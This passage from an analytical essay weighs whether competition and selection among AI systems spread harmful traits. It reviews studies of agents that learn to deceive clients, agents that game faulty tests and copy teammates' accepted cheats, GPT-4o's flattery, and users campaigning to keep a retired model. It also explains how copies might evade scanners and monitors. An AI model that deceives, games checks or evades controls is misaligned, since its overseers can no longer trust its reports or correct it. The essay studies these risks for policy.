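Judging by its title, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) seems to match Hendrycks's argument more closely. In the experiment, two agents compete for a contract, such as a technology project. Each agent is given details of its own skills, costs and weaknesses, but the client has only what the agents tell it. After a session, an agent reviews it and rewrites its own instructions. A separate language model with access to all the facts counts the false claims.

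Agents based on GPT-5 won 6 per cent of contracts before the rewriting and 48 per cent afterwards. The share of their statements that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent, even though they had no explicit permission to deceive. The five other models tested also won more often and included falsehoods in a larger share of their statements.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once almost everyone uses it. Showing this would have required letting bidding agents with different strategies spread according to their success, then testing whether a few honest ones could gain ground among many deceivers. Their agents did not copy each other. Each one revised its own instructions after a single session, so new versions inherited from old ones, but more successful strategies were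 not copied more often.

The agents were also deceptive before any rewriting began. Without explicit permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. When the researchers told agents to look for honest strategies, some still did very well, and Google's Gemini won every contract. Fewer of these agents' statements contained falsehoods, but Gemini's agents made more distinct false claims per session than under the neutral instructions, so "honest" overstates how truthful they were.

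Incentives explain the change more simply than evolution does. The agents were in the same position as the managers of Alder and Birch. They knew they were competing, saw whether they had won and thought about how to do better. With neutral instructions, Gemini explicitly decided to deceive in 80 per cent of its turns. The experiment is evidence that AI systems can take part in a race themselves, and the older argument can include them as additional players.

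### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Imitation is closer to selection, because a behaviour can spread instead of an agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

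In the main experiments, agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, with one agent set to cheat in every round, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. A company that tested each agent separately would have missed most of this cheating.

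If the unit of selection is the cheat, the Lewontin conditions are at least partly met. Solutions differ, agents learn them from each other, and cheats spread further than honest work. The agents themselves did not reproduce, and their weights stayed fixed. Vaid attributes the spread to social influence, since agents seem to take an "accepted" label as a sign of what the team permits. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when there was a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

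Other results suggest that imitation was only part of the cause. In the first round of team play, before there was anything to copy, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the tests. Agents also cheated 14 per cent of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, but never when the record was empty. So the faulty test encouraged cheating directly as well as helping cheats to spread.

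The behaviour also carried over poorly from one task to another. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the others). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Selection can't build a trait that disappears when the task changes, though a permanent record of accepted work might preserve it for longer. Vaid leaves open what happens when such cheats enter a shared memory or a training set.

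The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. If customers moved to models like that, selection among models would work against the spread of cheating within teams.

Another simulation has a design closer to Hendrycks's picture. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users choose a language model and an attitude for their assistants, and tend to copy users whose assistants perform better. The design therefore includes both inheritance and differential copying. But people wrote the attitudes in advance, including "selfish" and "collective" ones, so the simulation can show which of them spreads but not how a trait nobody chose would appear.

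### The GPT-4o update

Evidence from products in public use is harder to interpret, because nobody runs a control without selection. The best-documented case of an unwanted trait is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later.

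OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more flattering. The company had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked useful separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The small group of users who trialled the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

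GPT‑4o's sycophancy was clearly unintended, since OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI observed in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". This resembles a correlated trait, but selection was not necessarily the cause, since most of the change came from training, which altered one model in response to a reward.

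One step involved selection. OpenAI compared the old version with the new one and, partly because users preferred the new one, released it to everybody. This is selection in the minimal sense, with a population of two and a company making the choice. It helped an existing trait spread but didn't produce it. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI optimised for a poor measure, users' immediate approval, in both training and the trial.

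The episode also supports the critics who expect developers to correct bad traits. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. But the flattery was obvious to users. A similar change in a less visible trait could have passed the same tests and remained.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The later history of GPT-4o is closer to what Hendrycks predicted. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Fortune* as a second revolt by users who had already saved the model once.

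Hendrycks describes a hypothetical chatbot so charming that its users would object to its being switched off. GPT-4o seems to fit this description, and it didn't need to have desires to do so. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called it a companion and described its successors as "cold" and "soulless", and that one researcher warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

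Affection was only one of the reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of personal attachment in 402 of them, or 27 per cent. Other users had spent months adapting their work to the model's habits and complained that OpenAI had removed a tool they relied on. Their complaint is closer to Hendrycks's example of the entangled system. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), assigned about 11 per cent of the posts it could classify to collective action and 30 per cent to people's experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI.

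The campaign gave GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reports that users' comments also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got a warmer personality and more ways to adjust it. So a trait that people had grown attached to helped keep a model in use, which is differential survival, and its developer then built something similar into the successors, which is a form of inheritance.

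But the case is weak evidence that selection produces traits nobody chose, because users asked for warmth and OpenAI decided to supply it. It is also a single case, and OpenAI eventually retired the model anyway. When it announced the final retirement, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The campaign also didn't defend the flattering April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn months before. To show that users' attachment generally keeps models in service longer, someone would have to compare how long many models last, accounting for how well they work and what they cost to run.

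### Family trees of open models

Open models provide a much larger population. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers often record which existing model they started from. These records form family trees. One IBM model has 146 descendants over five generations.

The researchers compared models by their descriptions on the platform, including their licence, languages and intended task. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, so traits are inherited. But two models adapted from the same parent were on average more similar to each other than to the parent, a pattern that random copying errors would not produce.

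If a parent model has 100 traits and each successor changes 10 of them at random, each successor shares 90 traits with the parent, but two successors share only about 81 with each other. If both successors instead change the same 10 traits in the same way, they still share 90 with the parent but all 100 with each other. The Hugging Face families look more like the second case. Developers who adapt a model tend to change it in similar directions. Hendrycks's stricter conditions for selection rule out this "developmental bias".

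Some of the resulting trends were probably unplanned. Licences changed in 15 per cent of the recorded steps from parent to successor, usually from restrictive terms to more permissive ones, and sometimes apparently in breach of the original licence. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English. The documents describing successor models were about half as long as those describing their parents, and about 30 per cent of the successors' documents contained a phrase showing that software had generated them.

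These trends may reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits, as Laufer and colleagues suggest. But they are transmission changes, not products of selection, because the study compares each successor with its parent. Documentation would become thinner in this way even if every model had exactly one successor. The trends also don't show that anyone chose a target badly, since a developer who skips the paperwork may be saving time.

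Selection would show up as a difference in the number of successors. For example, models with permissive licences might have more successors than similar models with strict licences. Someone could look for this in the family trees and download counts in the published data. Those data would not measure honesty or obedience, because the study covers what developers write about their models, not how the models behave.

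### Traits that pass through training data

Selection can act on a behavioural trait only if later models inherit it, and they may inherit it without anyone noticing. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model to be obsessed with an animal, for example cats, and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats.

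This could matter a great deal for the evolutionary argument because companies often train new models on the output of existing ones. Developers might pass on a bad trait even after removing every visible trace of it from the data. In the previous section's terms, redesign would then remove the trait from fewer successors, so it might spread with even a small advantage.

However, the effect seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. The effect appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, but it disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

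The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, training a second model on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves raised the rate at which the second model mentioned wolves from 9 to 50 per cent, but only if its system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty prompt, the rate was 13 per cent. Nief and colleagues call this an "unstable channel" for passing on behaviour. They couldn't explain the stronger effects that Cloud's team found with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

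These experiments show unintended inheritance, but not selection. The researchers chose which model would be the teacher, and a teacher's love of wolves didn't affect how many students it had. Selection would occur if developers preferred some models as teachers and those models happened to share a hidden trait. The trait would then spread as more students were trained from those teachers, as inaccuracy spread with brevity in the token market. A poor measure of success might explain why developers chose those teachers, but not how the trait reached the students.

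### Self-preservation and dominance

The evidence for unintended change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that selection caused it. Among these studies, only Pilgrim and colleagues combined inheritance and differential copying with a neutral condition, which let them identify selection as the cause of a harmful trait that nobody had rewarded.

That trait was inaccuracy, which is very different from a drive to survive. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that agents that save money by giving useless answers resemble Hendrycks's selfish systems, since their prompts spread at the buyer's expense. The agents do fit Hendrycks's broad definition, but they didn't try to avoid bankruptcy and didn't know it was possible. When one founder's descendants took over the market, they did so by being cheap and gained no power over anybody.

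None of these studies shows selection producing self-preservation or a tendency to dominate. Simulations in which agents must compete to survive can produce similar-looking behaviour, but it may have another source. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents under survival pressure attacked each other and hoarded resources, although their prompts contained no instructions about how to behave. The researchers attribute this to the language model's original training, which they compare to "genetic memory". When they changed the rules so that every agent survived but only some could reproduce, the attacks stopped.

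This supports Drexler's view that models learn self-protective behaviour by imitating human writing. An extended version of the arithmetic market could test whether selection also favours such behaviour. Some agents might discover a way to delay their own removal at the buyer's expense, even though no prompt had mentioned it. If prompts that led to this behaviour became more common under competition but not under random replacement, selection would have favoured a form of self-preservation that nobody had asked for.

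## Whether the evolutionary account changes what regulators should do

If competition can spread a trait that nobody chose, rules aimed at developers' choices may not be enough. Regulators can change how much developers gain from carelessness, change which traits succeed in the market, or control who may copy and modify AI systems. The race argument and the evolutionary account both support much of this, though for different reasons.

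| Remedy | Reason in the race argument | Reason in the evolutionary account |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm, agreements to slow down | Haste stops paying | Careless variants lose their advantage |
| Tests, standards, conditions on government purchases | Rivals bear the same cost of caution | Harmful traits spread less, if the tests detect them |
| Limits on copying and modification | None, unless copying changes the payoffs | Harmful variants leave fewer successors |

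In the customs example, a fine above £20,000 removes both a manager's reason to choose the loose agent and the advantage that lets that agent spread. Hendrycks ends the 2023 paper by urging companies and nations to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures", and a game theorist could give the same advice without the evolutionary account.

The evolutionary account makes a small difference to how regulators should handle testing. If a test is compulsory, Alder and Birch can both run it without losing ground to each other, and the race argument gives regulators little reason to do more. But suppose both assistants pass, Birch's only barely, and customers prefer Birch's. The average assistant in use then gets worse every year, even though every product is approved. The evolutionary account therefore gives regulators a reason to monitor the whole market over time as well as approve individual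 products.

The accounts differ most over whether to restrict the copying of models. The evolutionary account gives a reason to restrict it, but the game between Alder and Birch does not. A government might also have a reason unrelated to evolution, such as keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich use two older technologies to show that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich credit this improvement to advances in physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who care about safety. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident thoroughly, and those that cut corners can go out of business. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to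 its bankruptcy.

Hendrycks cites aviation as a model for AI regulation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service, and deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. Hendrycks adds that aviation rules are "written in blood", because they followed fatal accidents, and argues that AI rules should come before disasters.

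In the other case, nuclear power, early critics predicted that competition between suppliers would gradually erode reactor safety and help spread nuclear weapons. According to Boudry and Friederich, nuclear power instead became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. The record on weapons is more mixed. Some early civilian programmes helped military ones, but governments have also offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build bombs.

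These cases refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. They can't show how much of the improvement came from customers and how much from regulators, because both had an influence throughout. Some analysts also think nuclear safety rules became so strict that they held the industry back, which is what companies in an AI race most want to avoid.

Boudry and Friederich themselves identify two ways in which AI may be harder to regulate, one of which is its range of uses. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and those trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch a few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment. AI could do harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, by concentrating power in a few hands, by seizing resources for itself, or in ways nobody has yet thought of.

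They accept that this makes it harder to keep AI safe, but they don't think it would favour selfish systems, since a system with many uses will face many tests set by people with different requirements. This reasoning has the same weakness as the argument that diverse customers prevent convergence, because even a large number of tests gives no protection against a trait that none of them measures.

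AI is also more opaque than a nuclear reactor. Engineers understand why a reactor melts down, while AI systems often surprise the people who built them. Boudry and Friederich compare this to plant breeding, in which people still irradiate genes at random and see what results, and again conclude that selection isn't blind. Even if they are right, regulators still face the harder half of the problem, which is recognising a dangerous trait whatever produced it.

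### Rules as part of the environment

Some critics say that regulation makes AI unlike nature, since no laws govern which lions may breed. The usual reply is that laws are part of the environment in which AI systems compete, as the climate is for lions. Karpf (2026) makes much the same point without biology in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others.

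The reply is correct, but it helps Hendrycks less than it seems. If regulators can make honesty profitable, selection will favour honest systems, which is what Boudry and Friederich expected. The difficulty is detecting dishonesty. In the customs example, if officials caught only one false declaration in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed £200,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If they never caught any, no fine would be large enough. Liability would then fail, and so would selection for honesty, because both depend on somebody noticing the harm.

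Aviation had an advantage here because plane crashes are hard to miss. An AI system that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people may cause a lot of harm without any single event that would prompt an investigation.

### Hendrycks's proposals

Hendrycks doesn't rely on tests alone, because systems that conceal bad behaviour can pass them. His 2023 paper groups its remedies under objectives, internal safety and institutions.

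Objectives, the rewards that developers use in training, are easy to get wrong. In one boat-racing game, an AI trained to score points never finished the course. It circled, hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" to keep an AI from pursuing a single value to such extremes. The AI would simulate delegates for rival moral theories and follow the outcome of their negotiations. If people think a theory has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, it gets 40 per cent of the delegates.

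Internal safety means examining or constraining what happens inside a system. An "artificial conscience" would be a separate module that blocks an agent's harmful plans even when nobody is watching. Researchers could also search a network for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other networks. Hendrycks warns that making AIs report their beliefs honestly wouldn't be enough, because a system that had deceived itself about a dangerous plan could honestly report that the plan was safe.

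Hendrycks proposes treaties, regulation like the FAA's, and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would restrain any system trying to dominate the rest. The coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members colluded against people.

Most of this advice would appeal to someone who worried about a single badly trained system and had no interest in evolution. The exception is Hendrycks's advice not to give AIs legal rights for several decades, which rests on the evolutionary argument that rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems persist. That advice is incomplete, because users who campaigned for GPT-4o kept it in service for months even though it had no such rights.

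Hendrycks accepts that each of these measures has flaws and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. A stack of slices can still block the light if their holes are in different places.

### When imperfect control backfires

Müller and colleagues think that incomplete controls can make matters worse. In a passage of their April paper that Boudry quotes, they write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it creates the strongest pressure to evade containment. Just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, any control of evolvable AI that is less than 100 per cent effective would favour systems that can escape it. They therefore want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

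Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and 10 of them can hide from a scanner. The scanner deletes 99 per cent of the rest, leaving about 10 visible copies and 10 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 1 to 50 per cent. If the survivors multiply until there are 1,000 again, a second scan leaves about 5 visible copies and 500 hidden ones, and the scanner is then almost useless.

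This happens only if the survivors multiply. If a person has to approve each new copy, the first scan leaves 20 copies and the second leaves about 10. Nearly all of those 10 can hide, but there are no more copies that can hide than at the start.

The argument also holds only if the control removes most of the population. An antibiotic kills nearly all the bacteria, which leaves the resistant ones with little competition. A safety test on commercial models removes only the few that misbehave openly, and well-behaved models can take the customers of those removed. Escaping the control therefore brings a large advantage in the ecosystem scenario, where people are trying to delete every copy, but not necessarily in the breeder scenario, where a system can survive by behaving well.

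Even in medicine, imperfect control often works. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) point out that most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples in British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after its introduction, whereas most human vaccines have kept working for decades or longer. Smallpox died out because no strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people.

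They attribute the contrast to two features of vaccines. A vaccine usually acts before an infection takes hold, when there are few microbes and so few mutants. It also prompts the immune system to attack many targets at once, while a drug usually attacks very few. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin.

Both features should matter for AI systems that copy themselves. If one copy in 100 can evade a scanner, a group of 10 copies has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an evader, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains one. Acting early therefore makes a large difference, unless evasive systems are already in circulation.

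Now suppose there are three controls, that one copy in 100 can evade each, and that evading one doesn't help with the others. Only one copy in a million can evade all three. If people use the controls together on 1,000 copies, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that any survive. But if they use them one at a time, and the survivors multiply back to 1,000 after each round, about 10 copies survive each round. After the third round, the survivors can evade all three controls.

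This supports Hendrycks's stack of imperfect measures, as long as the measures have different weaknesses. Kennedy and Read describe a bacterium in farmed fish that overcame vaccination because a single mutation got it past several immune defences at once. An AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested could similarly defeat every behavioural test at once.

Marek's disease in chickens is another of their exceptions. The vaccines prevented illness but not infection or transmission, and the virus later overcame two generations of vaccine. A safety measure that suppresses an agent's visible misbehaviour but lets it keep copying itself could fail in the same way.

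So the claim by Müller and colleagues is too general. Biologists can design treatments to suppress "escape evolution", as Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad (2023) explain in *Steering and controlling evolution*. But the comparison with microbes is too optimistic in one respect. Unlike bacteria, a capable AI system might understand the controls and work out how to evade three at once, without any rounds of selection.

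*Interactive Alignment* (2026) draws more practical lessons from antibiotic resistance. Medical researchers sometimes expose microbes to controlled doses of a drug to learn how resistance is likely to develop. Researchers could test AI agents in a similar way, under containment and reporting rules that become stricter as the agents' abilities increase. The paper also suggests keeping some capability in reserve, so that the models monitoring AI agents are stronger than the agents in general use and unfamiliar to them. But a company that keeps its best model for monitoring gives up the revenue from selling it, so regulators would have to deal with the race before they could get companies to do this.

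### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but they argue that regulators can't enforce it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. In July 2026, they proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look at the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself without human help.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist.
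- It has ways of varying these, such as rewriting them or merging models.
- Something selects among the versions, such as rewards, benchmark scores or sales.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

They mention a recent system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory, model merge and other component came from. They could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, and only if they could revoke every variant. The agent would also have to accept being shut down in conditions unlike those of its training.

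Keeping lineage records is the clearest example of a remedy that the race argument would not suggest. The records would be useful even to someone who doubted that selection matters, because they would help distinguish selection from redesign.

But Rana and Singh give no numbers and don't explain how to combine the five properties. The arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues had only three of them, because a program did the copying and the agents had no access to the outside world. Regulators who acted only on systems with all five properties would ignore that market, even though inaccuracy spread in it. If they instead acted on any system with at least one, they would cover almost every commercial product, because companies compete on performance.

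One possible threshold is the average number of copies that each unsupervised copy makes before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If it is 0.8, 1,000 copies shrink to about 107 after ten generations, and if it is 1.2, they grow to about 6,200. Inspectors could estimate this number in a closed network before an agent's release, though the agent might behave differently outside it.

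### The two pacing proposals of 2026

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, is almost exactly the race argument. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation the same way. The proposal is one of the remedies that change payoffs, because a company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals have to slow down too.

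The signatories also worry that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. This worry, like their other reason, doesn't depend on evolution, because it could come true with only one AI system in the world and no population for selection to act on.

The plan Amodei published in November 2026 combines several kinds of measure. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, which all affect the traits that reach the market. It would let the government block dangerous training, which limits what developers may create. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. In an earlier essay, Amodei used the FAA as a model for AI regulation, as Hendrycks did in 2023.

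Anthropic has already adopted its own wait of only 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The race argument would lead us to expect the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90, because a company may accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if the law imposes it on everybody. Karpf, writing about Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, agreed that a commercial race to the bottom was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A rule that slowed every company equally could also help the leader stay ahead.

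The wait is the part of the plan closest to an evolutionary remedy, because it gives people time to find a model's faults before its successor inherits them. It would also mean fewer generations in a given period. With monthly releases, a trait with a 10 per cent advantage could spread through almost all models in eight years. If the wait kept generations two to three months apart, this would take 16 to 24 years.

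But the wait would make just as much sense for a company with no rivals and only one line of models, since a hidden fault could still pass from each model to the next. The case for waiting depends on inheritance, not on differences in fitness, so it doesn't need natural selection.

The evolutionary account is more useful for finding what the plan leaves out. The wait applies to models that help build other models, but it doesn't slow the copying of prompts and agents. If customers replace their agents daily, a trait with a 10 per cent daily advantage can spread from 1 to 75 per cent of agents during a 60-day wait.

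The plan is also aimed at the leading laboratories. After a vaccination campaign, strains that the vaccine was not designed to target sometimes become more common. Kennedy and Read distinguish this from resistance because the vaccine still works against the strains it does target. Similarly, Amodei's rules could work for every model they cover while customers move to models they don't cover. The same risk follows from the race argument, but that argument gives regulators no particular reason to check which prompts and agents are spreading while the laboratories wait.
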